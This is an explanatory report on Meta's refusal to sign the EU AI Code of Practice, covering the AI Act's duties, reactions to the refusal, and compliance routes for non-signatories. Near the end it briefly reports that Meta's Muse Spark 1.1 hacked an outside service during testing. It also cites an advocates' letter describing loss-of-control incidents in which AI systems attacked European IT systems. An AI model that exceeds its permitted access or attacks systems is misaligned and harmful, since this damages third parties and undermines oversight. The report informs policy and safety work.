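# Meta's Refusal to Sign the EU AI Code of Practice: Reactions and Legal Consequences

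## What did Meta refuse to sign, and what did the law require of it anyway?

On 18 July 2025 Meta Platforms, the American company that owns Facebook and Instagram and develops the Llama and Muse AI models, announced that it would not sign the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the Code). The Code is a voluntary rulebook that developers of large AI models can follow to comply with the AI Act, the EU's law on artificial intelligence. Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, made the announcement on LinkedIn eight days after the European Commission, the EU's executive, published the final text.

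The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, came into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. Since 2 August 2025, it has imposed binding duties on every company that offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU, including those that, like Meta, did not sign the Code. A company that did not sign has to show in some other way that it meets these duties, and can expect more inspections, as *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice* (Kroet, 2025) reported on the day of the refusal.

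### The two tiers of duties

A general-purpose AI model is one that can perform a wide range of tasks and that other companies can build into many different products. Gil Gasiola's *The GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) gives GPT-4, Gemini, Llama and Mistral as examples. The duties apply to the provider, meaning the company that develops such a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. Meta is the provider of Llama and Muse.

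Article 53 of the Act applies to all providers. They must keep technical documentation of the model, including how they trained and tested it, and give this documentation on request to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises them. They must give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limits. They need a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including a way to respect rightsholders' opt-outs from text and data mining. They must also publish a summary of the content they used for training, following a template from the AI Office.

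A provider that releases a model under a free and open licence, and publishes its weights (the learned numbers that make the model work), architecture and usage information, does not have to provide the documentation for the AI Office or for downstream companies. It must still provide the copyright policy and the training summary.

This exemption matters to Meta, whose approach to openness has become mixed. Constantin (2026), in *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier*, noted that the company had opened a smaller Muse model but kept its flagship closed. When Meta released Muse Wonder, its most capable model, in October 2026, it had not said whether it would publish the weights. Constantin treats that choice as deciding Meta's obligations under the Act. The choice matters less for the largest models, because the exemption does not cover models with systemic risk.

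Those models fall under Article 55, which adds a further set of duties to the ones in Article 53. A model with systemic risk is one whose capabilities are high enough that its failure or misuse could do large-scale harm across the EU. The Act contains a presumption that any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations belongs in this class. Its provider must:

- evaluate the model, including through adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it misbehave;
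- assess and reduce the systemic risks it could pose;
- keep track of serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay;
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity.

Meta reported in its 2024 technical paper on Llama 3 that training the largest version took 3.8 × 10^25 operations, nearly four times the threshold. The AI Office can enforce both tiers of duties from August 2026 for new models and from August 2027 for models already on the market when the duties began.

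### The Code

Articles 53 and 55 are short and do not specify what a sufficient risk assessment looks like, or how many days a provider has before a delay becomes undue. The Code is meant to supply this detail. Thirteen independent experts drafted it with input from over 1,000 stakeholders, including model providers, small companies, academics, AI safety experts, rightsholders and civil society groups, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). Gil Gasiola puts the number of stakeholders at more than 1,400. The Act called for codes to be ready by 2 May 2025, but the final text appeared on 10 July, about three weeks before providers' duties began.

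The Code has three separately written chapters, which the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* matches to articles of the Act. The transparency and copyright chapters are for all providers and correspond to Article 53. The safety and security chapter is only for the few companies with the most advanced models and corresponds to Article 55.

The Transparency chapter is largely a form on which a provider records the information the Act requires it to document. The Copyright chapter expands the Act's one-line duty to have a copyright policy into several commitments. Signatories agree not to bypass paywalls and similar barriers when collecting web data, to exclude sites known for piracy, to obey machine-readable instructions that site owners use to refuse crawlers, to take steps against infringing output, and to give rightsholders a way to complain.

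The Safety and Security chapter is by far the longest. Signatories commit to write a framework for managing systemic risk before they need it, to analyse specified dangers, and to send the AI Office a report on each model they release. The dangers include help with chemical or biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of human control over the model. Signatories also agree to fixed deadlines for first reporting a serious incident, ranging from two days for a major disruption of critical infrastructure to fifteen days for some other serious harms.

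The Code is voluntary because Parliament and the member states put the duties in the Act itself and left the AI Office to encourage codes of practice as one means of meeting them. The thirteen experts had no power to legislate. By signing, a company signals its intention to adhere to the Code, according to the European Commission's *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), and in return the Commission offers a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty. Signing has no other formal effect, but in practice the Code has more weight than the word "voluntary" suggests. ALLAI's *GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), a policy analysis from the Netherlands, describes it as the default way to demonstrate compliance.

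### Kaplan's statement

In February 2025, well before the code was final, Kaplan, Meta's new head of global affairs, said the company would not sign it (Euronews, 2025). At a Meta event in Brussels on 4 February, he called the draft "unworkable and infeasible" and complained of unnecessary hurdles for Western open-source models, according to Agence Europe's *Meta says future European AI Code of Practice is “infeasible”* (2025).

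TheFly's *Meta Platforms won't sign EU's AI code, Kaplan says* quotes at length from Kaplan's one-paragraph July post. "Europe is heading down the wrong path on AI," Kaplan wrote. Meta would not sign because the Code creates "a number of legal uncertainties for model developers" and contains "measures which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act". Kaplan also pointed to opposition among European businesses and policymakers, and warned that the overreach would "throttle the development and deployment of frontier AI models in Europe" and stunt European companies that want to build on such models.

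Kaplan did not name any specific measure, chapter or uncertainty, so both reasons are hard to test. The Commission takes the opposite view from Meta on legal uncertainty, presenting certainty as the main benefit of signing. It also published guidelines on the scope of the model rules on the same day as Kaplan's post, which does not mention them.

The claim that the Code exceeds the Act is more substantial. Articles 53 and 55 do not set model providers a two-day deadline or mention a complaints desk for rightsholders. Defenders of the Code can answer that a duty to report "without undue delay" has to mean some number of days, and that choosing one is interpretation rather than new law. They can add that nobody has to accept a measure in a voluntary document. That second answer fails if the AI Office comes to judge non-signatories by the Code, because Meta could then be held in practice to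 measures that have no basis in the Act. Kaplan did not spell this argument out, but it is probably the best reading of the complaint.

The omission of copyright is also noticeable. In the same month, Maxwell Pritt, a lawyer suing several AI companies, presented internal messages from Meta staff at a US congressional hearing. The messages indicated that staff knew they were training models on illegally obtained content, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Meta rejects EU’s AI Code of Practice*. A company in that position has an obvious interest in what the Copyright chapter would commit it to, but it is not publicly known whether this played any part in Meta's decision.

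Meta's lobbying has narrowed the complaint only a little. Germany's public lobbying register has two entries on the subject from Facebook Germany, the company's local subsidiary. The first, the Lobbyregister's *Änderungen des EU KI-Gesetzes zur Stärkung der Kohärenz mit bestehenden EU-Rechtsvorschriften* (2025), predates the refusal by three weeks. The subsidiary called for a pause in implementing the AI Act, a longer enforcement timetable, and a better fit with the EU's copyright directive and its Digital Services Act, the law on online platforms. In the second, the Lobbyregister's *Änderungen am EU Regulierungsrahmen für KI* (2025), from September 2025, it asked for the Commission to revise and harmonise the Code, the guidelines and the transparency templates. These summaries identify the documents Meta wants changed but not the specific measures, though the conflict with copyright and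 platform law gives some idea of why it wants changes. Any further detail would be in the short position papers attached to the entries, the most recent of which Facebook Germany sent to the German government in March 2026.

### The "Stop the Clock" letter

Kaplan supported his position with an open letter that European business leaders had sent to Commission President Ursula von der Leyen earlier in July. The EU AI Champions Initiative, a business coalition led by the investment firm General Catalyst, published it under the title "Stop the Clock". The signatories asked for a two-year pause before key obligations of the AI Act took effect for general-purpose models and for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or medical devices. They complained that EU rules had become unclear, overlapping and increasingly complex.

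The letter supports Meta's decision less than the post implies. The Commission had not yet released the final Code, so the signatories could not have been objecting to it. They cited its absence as one reason for wanting a delay. They worried about European AI developers and about the ability of ordinary industries to use AI, and did not mention frontier models. At least two companies whose heads signed the letter, the French model developer Mistral and the German image-model maker Black Forest Labs, are now signatories of the Code.

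Sources also disagree about who signed the letter. In TheFly's version of the post, Kaplan cited 44 businesses, "including Bosch, Siemens, SAP, Airbus and BNP". Airbus and BNP Paribas are on the list of signatories, but Bosch, Siemens and SAP are neither among the 58 names now on the initiative's website nor among the fifty that RCR Wireless' *Major European enterprises urge EU to ‘stop the clock’ on AI Act* printed at the time. Siemens Energy, a separate company, did sign. According to Techzine's *CEOs of Siemens and SAP*, Siemens's chief executive, Roland Busch, had refused to sign a letter asking for postponement because it did not go far enough. The article linked that letter to Google and Meta, among others. Three days after the post, LatestLY's *Meta refuses to sign EU's AI Code of Practice* quoted it with "over 40" businesses and no company names, so Kaplan may have corrected it.

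The Commission had already turned the request down. Its spokesperson Thomas Regnier told reporters on 4 July, "There is no stop the clock," according to IAPP's *European Commission holds firm on AI Act implementation timeline*. The duties for model providers began on schedule. The letter's signatories later got part of what they wanted when the AI Omnibus, a 2026 regulation amending the Act, postponed the rules for high-risk systems.

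### Who signed and who did not

The Commission announced the first 26 signatories on 1 August 2025, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). The Commission's list as of September 2026 has 21 full signatories. They include Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft and ServiceNow, and the model developers OpenAI, Anthropic, Cohere, Mistral AI, Aleph Alpha and Black Forest Labs. The other ten are WRITER, Pleias, Open Hippo, LINAGORA, Fastweb, Dweve, Domyn, Bria AI, Almawave and AI Studio Delta. Meta is still absent, as are the large Chinese developers, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot. Meta is the only leading American developer of frontier models that has not signed any part of the code.

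xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, signed the Safety and Security chapter alone. For transparency and copyright it has to demonstrate compliance through what the Act calls alternative adequate means. Meta could have done the same, or the opposite: it could have kept the documentation form and rejected the safety chapter, or accepted the safety commitments and fought over copyright. It turned down all three chapters, and Kaplan gave no reason that applied to one of them more than another.

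A year later Meta signed a different EU code, on the transparency of AI-generated content, which covers telling people when a text, image or video comes from AI. De Biase (2026), in *Anche Meta accetta lo standard europeo per la trasparenza dei contenuti*, inferred from this that the company had finally been won over to the European approach. Meta did not say so itself, and the signature does not affect its status under the Code for general-purpose models.

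## How did EU institutions, civil society and AI safety advocates respond?

Few people in Brussels seem to have responded publicly to Meta's refusal itself. The Commission gave a short statement. Most other reactions from the summer of 2025 concern the Code as a whole, and several came before Kaplan's post.

### The European Commission

Thomas Regnier, the Commission's spokesperson for digital matters, told Bloomberg in a statement that providers that do not sign "will have to demonstrate other means of compliance" and "may be exposed to more regulatory scrutiny", according to Engadget's *Meta says it won't sign the EU's AI code of practice*. This treats the Code as the benchmark, and a company that complies another way has to justify it. Kroet's report presented more inspections as certain, while Regnier said only that more scrutiny was possible. He did not suggest that Meta had broken any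 rule by refusing to sign.

Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for tech sovereignty, invited every provider to sign when the Code came out on 10 July. Andrews reports in *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that she described the Code as "aligned with their needs" because AI companies and other stakeholders had helped to design it. Neither she nor any named AI Office official seems to have commented publicly on Meta's decision.

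The refusal came during a wider dispute between Brussels and Washington over technology rules. Engadget noted that President Trump had pressed the EU in April 2025 to abandon the AI Act. After the two sides reached a trade deal that summer, the US Commerce Secretary did not rule out further talks on Europe's "attack on our tech companies", according to Chatham House's *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025). The dispute may have been why the Commission kept its answer brief, but there is no direct evidence of this.

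### The European Parliament

Parliament's main reaction came on 16 July, two days before the refusal, from the co-chairs of the working group that follows how the Commission implements the AI Act. They are Brando Benifei, an Italian social democrat who had been one of Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act, and Michael McNamara, an Irish liberal. According to CADE's *European Parliament working group welcomes GPAI Code of Practice finalisation* (2025), they called on all providers to sign the Code and implement it in full, as a sign of good faith and commitment to European values. They also warned against signatures that change nothing in practice, and said the Code's effect would depend on how well the AI Office monitors it.

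Leading EU lawmakers gave the Code qualified support. They called it a "compromise that retains core protections", according to MLex's *Leading EU lawmakers give blessing to AI Act’s code of practice* (2025), and a "necessary first layer of protection", according to Agence Europe's *AI Code of Practice*. *AI Code of Practice* also noted that nobody yet knew whether the big suppliers would sign. Benifei had told Andrews more bluntly, in a separate statement, that model providers had won "important concessions" and so had "no excuse not to uphold the Code".

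Meta did what the two co-chairs had asked companies not to do, but no MEP appears to have commented publicly on its decision, at least in English, German or Italian. The closest to a parliamentary comment is *The European Union's AI code of practice* (Marcelin and Apraxine, 2025), a briefing that Parliament's research service wrote for MEPs in August. It notes that Meta refused to sign and states that getting the signatures of all major providers "would be an important step" in implementing the Act. The briefing is background material and does not express an official position of Parliament.

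### Does the Code go beyond the Act?

The people who negotiated the Act had argued the opposite in the spring of 2025, before Kaplan complained that the Code exceeds the Act. In late March, seven current and former MEPs from four political groups wrote to Virkkunen about the third draft of the Code. Carme Artigas, who had led the negotiations for the member states during Spain's presidency of the Council, also signed the letter.

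They objected that the draft let providers of the most powerful models choose whether to assess several risks to fundamental rights and democracy. They wrote that this "was never the intention of the trilogue agreement", the final deal between Parliament, the member states and the Commission. They told Virkkunen to reject the Code if necessary, according to ANSA's *Draft code on AI models biased in favor of Big Tech* (2025).

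The negotiators based their legal argument on the Act's definition of systemic risk, which covers negative effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The Act classifies a model as posing systemic risk based on its capabilities, or its size and reach. They argued that the provider of such a model must assess all the systemic risks the model poses. In their view, the draft wrongly applied the capability test again to the risks themselves, which made it optional to assess harms such as discrimination or election manipulation. They added that under EU case law only the legislature can settle the essential rules of a subject, so a code of practice cannot rewrite them.

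The drafters also had some support in the text, because the same definition refers to risks "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of these models. The negotiators were defending their own law, and a court would give more weight to its wording than to what they remember intending. Still, their letter is awkward for Kaplan, because they thought that if the Code was rewriting the Act in the spring, it was doing so in the companies' favour.

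The letter concerned a draft, however, and Kaplan rejected the final text. The experts changed the Code in both directions in between.

The final version has somewhat stronger provisions on fundamental rights than the third draft. Benifei told Andrews that the negotiators had secured important provisions on fundamental rights and copyright. The human-rights organisation WITNESS had criticised the draft's definition of systemic risk as narrow and easy to get around. Its *The EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) describes the final definition as clearer and more comprehensive, and welcomes the inclusion of threats to democracy and human rights. Signatories still have to examine only a few dangers in every case. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #59* (2025) lists four: weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation.

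The final Code contains weaker requirements on transparency and risk management. On 9 July, a cross-party group of MEPs protested to the Commission about the "last-minute removal of key areas" such as public transparency, and about weaker provisions on assessing and reducing risk, according to *AI Act code of practice draws 'great concern' from EU lawmakers* (Bertuzzi, 2025). The group included Benifei and McNamara, who welcomed the Code a week later. Its members maintained that the Code still narrowed the Act, and complained that most providers had reportedly received the full final draft while Parliament had not been consulted, according to Andrews. The law firm Paul, Weiss also advised clients, in *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General Purpose AI*, that the final Code had lost detail on what a systemic-risk framework should contain and relied more on general principles.

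The copyright requirements, by contrast, became stricter. An earlier draft asked signatories only to make reasonable efforts to avoid sources that infringe copyright, but the final version requires them to exclude such sites, according to Digital Watch's *GPAI Code of Practice creates legal uncertainty for non-signatories*, which draws on an analysis by the law firm William Fry.

Kaplan's complaint is also strongest on copyright. CCIA Europe, a technology industry lobby group, made the same objection in *AI Act* (2025), a statement it issued on the day the Code appeared, and gave examples that Kaplan's post lacks. It said that the copyright section had "worsened" and named three measures that it considered outside the Act's remit: procedures for handling complaints, specific requirements for search engines, and vague processes for developing new opt-out mechanisms. It conceded that the safety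 measures had become clearer but still found them too prescriptive, particularly on external evaluations.

The Act does not specify any of these measures, and it is debatable how much detail its duty to have a copyright policy implies. Kaplan's claim is therefore defensible for parts of the Copyright chapter. It is much weaker for the Code as a whole, because the Code arguably requires less than the Act does when it comes to choosing which risks to assess.

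Because Meta didn't sign the Code, its compliance is judged directly against the Act. If the negotiators read the Act correctly, Meta must assess a wider range of risks than it would have as a signatory.

CCIA Europe said that signatories remained "at a disadvantage compared to non-signatories", which is hard to reconcile with Regnier's warning. Both could be right for a time, since signatories take on detailed commitments immediately, while extra scrutiny has little effect on non-signatories until the AI Office applies it.

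Other companies shared Meta's worry but signed anyway. Chatham House reported that Google's Kent Walker committed the company to the Code while saying that the EU's rules risked "slowing down Europe's development and deployment of AI". The think tank saw the number of reluctant signatories as a sign that most technology companies will complain about European rules and then try to comply.

### Rights-holders and civil society

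The copyright measures that CCIA Europe found excessive also failed to satisfy the rightsholders they were meant to protect. On 30 July, twelve days after Meta's refusal, forty organisations representing authors, performers, publishers and producers rejected the Code, the Commission's guidelines and the template for training summaries. Their *Joint statement by a broad coalition of rightsholders* (2025), published by IFPI, the recording industry's international federation, called the claim that the Code strikes a fair balance "a betrayal of the EU AI Act's objectives" and said that the package served only AI companies that "continuously infringe copyright".

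Part of this dispute is technical. Signatories must obey instructions to crawlers, including robots.txt, a file format that was not designed for copyright. Marcelin and Apraxine explain that rights-holders say it gives them too few options but have not agreed on a replacement, and that one researcher has counted six other available standards. The drafters therefore had no agreed alternative to write into the Code, which helps to explain why it provides for work on new opt-out methods and why CCIA Europe found that work vague.

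The rights-holders did not mention Meta. Its signature would probably have done little to satisfy them, given their opinion of the Code. They asked the Commission to meaningfully enforce Article 53 of the Act, which binds Meta whether or not it signs the Code.

Digital-rights groups had made their main objections in March. CDT's *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), a joint letter to Virkkunen, objected that the third draft had moved child sexual abuse material, non-consensual intimate images and fundamental rights into an appendix of voluntary measures. Fortune (2025) reported that the Commission responded that month by calling the draft a compromise and saying it would examine the final version before deciding whether to approve it.

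Other complaints concerned who influenced the drafting. Reporters Without Borders, the press-freedom organisation, withdrew from the consultations over what it called the "exorbitant weight of industry", according to De La Feld's *Key part of EU AI law under attack from hi-tech industry* (2025). Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* argued that big technology companies had used better access to weaken the text. Some groups did praise the process as inclusive but found it too fast and too technical for small organisations to follow, according to Chatham House. In early July, a coalition of civil society groups and academics asked for public transparency measures to be restored, above all for companies' risk-management documents, according to MLex's *Civil society, academics ask to enhance transparency in EU code* (2025).

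These groups thought the Code too weak, but they did not sympathize with companies that did not sign it. WITNESS regretted that the drafters had put private-sector interests ahead of requests for stronger rights protections, and that the Code lacked a more robust requirement for outside evaluation. It still urged developers of general-purpose models to adhere to the Code.

### AI safety advocates

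People mainly worried about catastrophic risks from AI wanted a stricter Code as well. According to the news site Pulse Z, a coalition that included Stuart Russell, a computer scientist known for work on AI safety, asked during the drafting for mandatory independent checks of models and more time to examine risky systems before anyone uses them. It also wanted fixed thresholds above which a model counts as too dangerous, and a way to handle unforeseen risks. The final Code partly met the first request. According to the Center for AI Safety, it can require outside evaluators when a model poses more risk than those already on the EU market.

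That organisation, an American non-profit, welcomed the Code for turning some of the field's own practices, such as published safety frameworks, into formal commitments. It predicted that frontier companies were "very likely to comply" and suggested that similar US legislation might therefore matter less. The prediction held for most of Meta's American rivals, but Meta soon became a large exception. The same newsletter reported that Meta had spent $14.3 billion on a 49 percent stake in the data company Scale AI as part of a new push towards superintelligence. The suggestion about US law looks weaker if a company with those resources can decline the Code's commitments.

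The most direct criticism of Meta came before the Code was final. After the company announced in February that it would not sign, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) responded in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*. Paul Nemitz had recently retired as a senior Commission official, and Amin Oueslati works at The Future Society, an AI governance non-profit. They argued that some in the EU had come to measure the Code's success by how many big American companies signed it, which let companies threaten not to sign to get a weaker text. They cited Meta's refusal, months before there was a final text to judge, as an example of how far the question of signing had become separated from the Code's content.

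Later events give this some support, since the safety provisions became lighter between the spring and July and Meta's answer did not change. But the copyright provisions became stricter in the same period, so Meta could have had a real objection to the final version even if it had already decided not to sign.

Nemitz and Oueslati also warned that refusal would be expensive. A company outside the Code has to do extra work to show that its own methods are good enough. They also expected American judges to treat failure to follow the Code as negligence when an AI model causes harm, and eventually to award punitive damages. The prediction about punitive damages is bold, since US courts generally require worse conduct than negligence before awarding them. They thought the Commission could formally adopt the Code and make its measures the official way of assessing compliance, whether or not Meta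 or any other company signed.

By November 2026 advocates were concentrating on enforcement. The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain wrote an open letter to the European Council, the body of EU heads of state and government. The MEPs Reinier van Lanschot and Lukas Sieper joined them, as did Russell and other researchers. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), they argued that systemic risk had risen sharply that year because the latest models had acquired dangerous cyberattack capabilities and AI systems had attacked European IT systems in loss-of-control incidents.

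They asked EU leaders to ensure full enforcement of the Act and the Code, with fines and removal from the market as the last steps. They also wanted the EU to build the capacity to check companies' claims about things such as computing power and test results, because the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. Finally, they asked the EU to support an international Technology Stability Board for AI, which Canada had proposed.

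Uuk's summary of the letter does not mention Meta. The call to enforce the Code has limited relevance to the company, because the AI Office cannot hold Meta to commitments it never made. The request for independent checks is more relevant, since Meta has to explain for itself how it complies with the Act and the AI Office needs a way to verify that explanation.

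## How can a company outside the Code show that it complies?

Meta can comply with the AI Act without the Code, but it has to choose its own methods and persuade the Commission that they are good enough. Article 53(4) sets this rule for the duties of all providers, and the European Commission's *Article 53* gives its wording as of July 2026. Article 55(2), which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* reproduces, has nearly the same wording for models with systemic risk.

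### Three routes and one legal presumption

A provider may rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard appears. Under Article 56, the AI Office and the AI Board, an EU body created by the Act, must ensure that such a code covers at least the duties of model providers. According to the European Parliament's research service (EPRS, 2025), providers "may be invited" to adhere to the code. The two bodies also assess whether a code is adequate, and they found that this one is.

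A provider may instead follow a harmonised standard, a European technical standard adopted at the European Commission's request. None seems to exist yet for general-purpose models. The Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat these standards as still to come. In a later FAQ, the Commission lists only the Code and alternative means as ways to comply.

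Any other provider, including Meta, "shall demonstrate alternative adequate means of compliance for assessment by the Commission". Neither article defines "adequate" or describes how the assessment works.

A signatory of the Code can use its adherence as evidence that it complies with the Act, but the Commission can still find that it has broken the Act. Only a harmonised standard carries a presumption of conformity, which means that a company that follows the standard counts as compliant with the duties it covers until someone shows otherwise. The guidelines state this difference and call a code a temporary tool. Some accounts overstate the Code's legal force, including RPC's *Navigating the AI Act* (2025), a law firm's briefing, which wrongly says that providers who sign the Code and comply with it "will be deemed to comply" with the Act.

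### What signatories and non-signatories can expect

The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The guidelines matter to Meta because the Commission has announced that it will base its enforcement on them.

Under the guidelines, non-signatories have to report their measures to the AI Office and explain how these ensure compliance. The Commission suggests that one way to do this is a gap analysis, which compares the company's measures with those in the Code. A gap is not necessarily a breach, since the company can argue that it meets the same duty in another way. The Commission also warns that it may send non-signatories more requests for information, because it will know less about how they comply and will need more detail, including on changes to a model after release.

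| | Signatories | Non-signatories |
|---|---|---|
| Focus of supervision | Whether the company keeps to the Code | Whether the company's own measures satisfy the Act |
| Documents for the AI Office | For the most advanced models, the safety framework and model reports that the Code prescribes | A report on how the company intends to comply |
| Explanation | The Code already links each measure to a duty | The company must make the link itself, for instance with a gap analysis |
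| Requests for information and for access to test models | No increase foreseen | Possibly more, throughout the model's life |
| Fines | The Commission may treat Code commitments as a mitigating factor | No similar credit for a company's own measures |

Signatories and non-signatories both send their documents through EU SEND, a secure platform. The European Commission's web page *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, which accompanies the full guidelines, lists the non-signatories' report as a separate type of submission.

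Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the draft and final guidelines, shows that the promise to focus on adherence to the Code was a late addition. The draft only called the Code a straightforward way to demonstrate compliance and told providers outside the Code to show alternative means of compliance. A company that signs some chapters, as xAI did, gets the benefits only for those chapters.

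### An example: assessing systemic risk

Article 55 requires a provider to assess and mitigate possible systemic risks "at Union level", whether they come from developing the model, placing it on the market or using it. To plan for this, Meta has to know which of its models the article covers, and outsiders cannot easily tell.

According to Fortune (2026), Meta claimed that its new methods match the capabilities of Llama 4 Maverick, its previous model, with less than a tenth of the computing power. This efficiency claim does not show how much computing power Meta used for any Muse model.

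Muse Spark Open, which Meta released in October 2026, could plausibly be on either side of the threshold of 10^25 operations, based on a rough calculation. The guidelines estimate training compute for some language models as six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens (the small pieces of text a model learns from). Muse Spark Open has 816 billion parameters but uses only 42 billion at a time, and the smaller number gives a better estimate for such models. Its training would therefore pass the threshold at about 40 trillion tokens. Two of the far smaller models in the guidelines' examples used 36 trillion. Meta would also have to count later training and the generation of any private synthetic data.

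A provider whose model is above the threshold can argue that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones and so does not belong in the class. That argument would be awkward for Meta to make about Muse Wonder, since it told the press that the model matches ChatGPT and Claude, as Constantin reported.

For models in the class, signatories of the Code commit to analysing four specified dangers, one of which is chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They also look for other risks to public health, safety and fundamental rights, and develop scenarios for how each risk could occur, according to the encyclopedia entry *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. They repeat the process until every risk is acceptable.

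Meta already has much of the material it would need to show compliance without the Code. In April 2026 it published a new version of its safety framework, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which it called more rigorous in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026). The framework covers chemical and biological weapons, cybersecurity and loss of control. For each area, Meta describes catastrophic outcomes and the scenarios that could lead to them, then tests whether a model would contribute substantially to any scenario.

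Meta rates a model's risk as "moderate or lower", "high" or "critical" before adding safeguards. It can release a model rated "high" only once safeguards have reduced the risk to "moderate or lower". Meta also promises to publish a report for each frontier release with the test results, safeguards and reasons for deployment.

Meta has applied this process several times. Its July report on Muse Spark 1.1 (Meta, 2026) states that, before safeguards, the model reached the "high" threshold, though not for loss of control. Meta released it after concluding that the safeguards had reduced the risk to "moderate or lower" in every area. The AI Office could learn a good deal from such a report. Meta could also give the Office the details it removes from public versions, because the Act protects trade secrets in these submissions.

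A gap analysis would still find several omissions in the framework. Its three areas do not include harmful manipulation, although the cybersecurity part covers mass scams. It also leaves out radiological and nuclear weapons. The largest gap concerns fundamental rights and harms to society, and it results from how Meta selects risks. The framework covers an outcome only if it is plausible, catastrophic, impossible to achieve today without general-purpose AI, and either immediate or beyond repair. Meta acknowledges that this excludes serious harms that are gradual or partly reversible, and assigns them to other internal processes.

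Meta could defend part of this selection by citing the Act's phrase "specific to the high-impact capabilities", which resembles its own test of whether a harm would be impossible without AI. The same phrase gave the Code's drafters some support. But the Act's definition of systemic risk explicitly covers harm to fundamental rights, and it does not require a harm to be sudden or irreversible. A slow increase in discrimination across many products could therefore be a systemic risk under the Act but fall outside Meta's criteria.

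To fill the gap, Meta could submit evidence from outside the framework. Its *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* also covers content safety and the model's behaviour, which Meta considers relevant to safety but handles outside its catastrophic-risk process. Meta would need to show that it assesses these matters as possible systemic risks and that bad results can change a release decision. Otherwise the AI Office would have test results without the risk assessment that Article 55 requires.

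The framework is also vague on incidents. Meta commits to reporting critical incidents "as appropriate", while the Act requires providers to report serious ones without undue delay. The Next Web's *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that Muse Spark 1.1 hacked an outside service during testing after a vendor left test environments online with safeguards disabled. Whether that counts as a serious incident under the Act depends on the harm it caused or the kind of security breach involved.

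Meta has since renamed its framework, and in October it tested Muse Spark Open against a "Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework", according to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). If the risks covered by the framework have changed, this comparison would change too. Meta released the model's weights with a model card and promised the full evaluation report for later, so the AI Office had no published report to rely on at the time of release.

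### The training-data summary

Providers have much less choice in how they meet the duty to publish a summary of their training content. The Act itself requires them to follow the AI Office's template, so Meta has to fill in the same form as Google or OpenAI and can't substitute its safety reports, however detailed they are.

For older Llama models, which have until August 2027, Meta can also omit information about training data from the summary if it no longer has that information or could recover it only with disproportionate effort. The summary must disclose and justify the omission.

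The Muse models probably cannot use the later deadline. The European Commission treats all versions that a provider builds from the same large pre-training run (the main stage of training) as one model, so a new release can sometimes have the same deadline as an older model. But Meta launched the first Muse Spark in April 2026 and said it had rebuilt its AI development from the ground up over the previous nine months, as Fortune reported.

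### How far does the open-source exemption help?

Meta could avoid some of this work by releasing models as open source. This would exempt it from the documentation duties and from the requirement that providers from outside the EU appoint a representative there. The exemption does not cover the training summary or models that carry systemic risk.

The Commission interprets "free and open-source" strictly. Anyone must be able to obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model without paying, and the licence may impose only limited conditions, such as a requirement to credit the developer or proportionate safety restrictions. The guidelines list several terms that disqualify a licence, including a ban on commercial use and a requirement to get an additional licence once monthly users exceed a certain number.

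Llama's licence has a term of this kind. Companies whose products had more than 700 million monthly users when Meta released the model must ask Meta for a separate licence. Very few companies are that large, but the guidelines make no exception for high thresholds. On the Commission's reading, Llama does not qualify, even though anyone can download the weights and most developers pay nothing. Meta could challenge that reading in court, but winning would not exempt the largest Llama 3 model, which is above the systemic-risk threshold.

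Muse Spark Open probably doesn't qualify for the exemption either. Meta describes its licence as having "limited commercial terms, which allow many developers to use the model for free". This implies that some developers can't use it for free, and the Commission counts free use up to a certain scale, with payment above it, as monetisation. *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026) reports that Meta now wants to keep Muse Wonder proprietary, which makes that model even less likely to qualify.

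The exemption is most likely to help Meta with its small models. Constantin mentions an open model with 30 billion parameters that Meta made by distillation, which means training a small model on a larger one's outputs. Under the guidelines, a provider does not have to count the computing power used for the larger model, so a distilled model can stay below the systemic-risk threshold even if the larger model is far above it. To qualify for the exemption, the distilled model would still need a licence without restrictions like Llama's.

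### Does staying outside mean more legal uncertainty, or less?

Kaplan gave "legal uncertainties" as a reason not to sign, and there is a reasonable case for that. A signatory takes on many specific commitments, and the wording of some may be open to dispute. *The AI Act's GPAI Code* (2025), an article on the March 2025 draft, examined ambiguities that it described as hidden policy choices. The Commission monitors whether signatories adhere to the Code, so each unclear commitment can lead to a dispute about what the company promised. A signatory accepts this risk without getting a legal presumption of compliance in return.

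The Code can also change. The European Commission plans to consider formal updates at least every two years. It would consider faster ones if there were an imminent threat of large-scale irreversible harm, but signatories would have to agree to a rapid update. When Kaplan wrote the post, it was still uncertain whether companies would be able to use the Code to show compliance. Andrews noted when the final text appeared that the Commission and the member states had not yet endorsed it.

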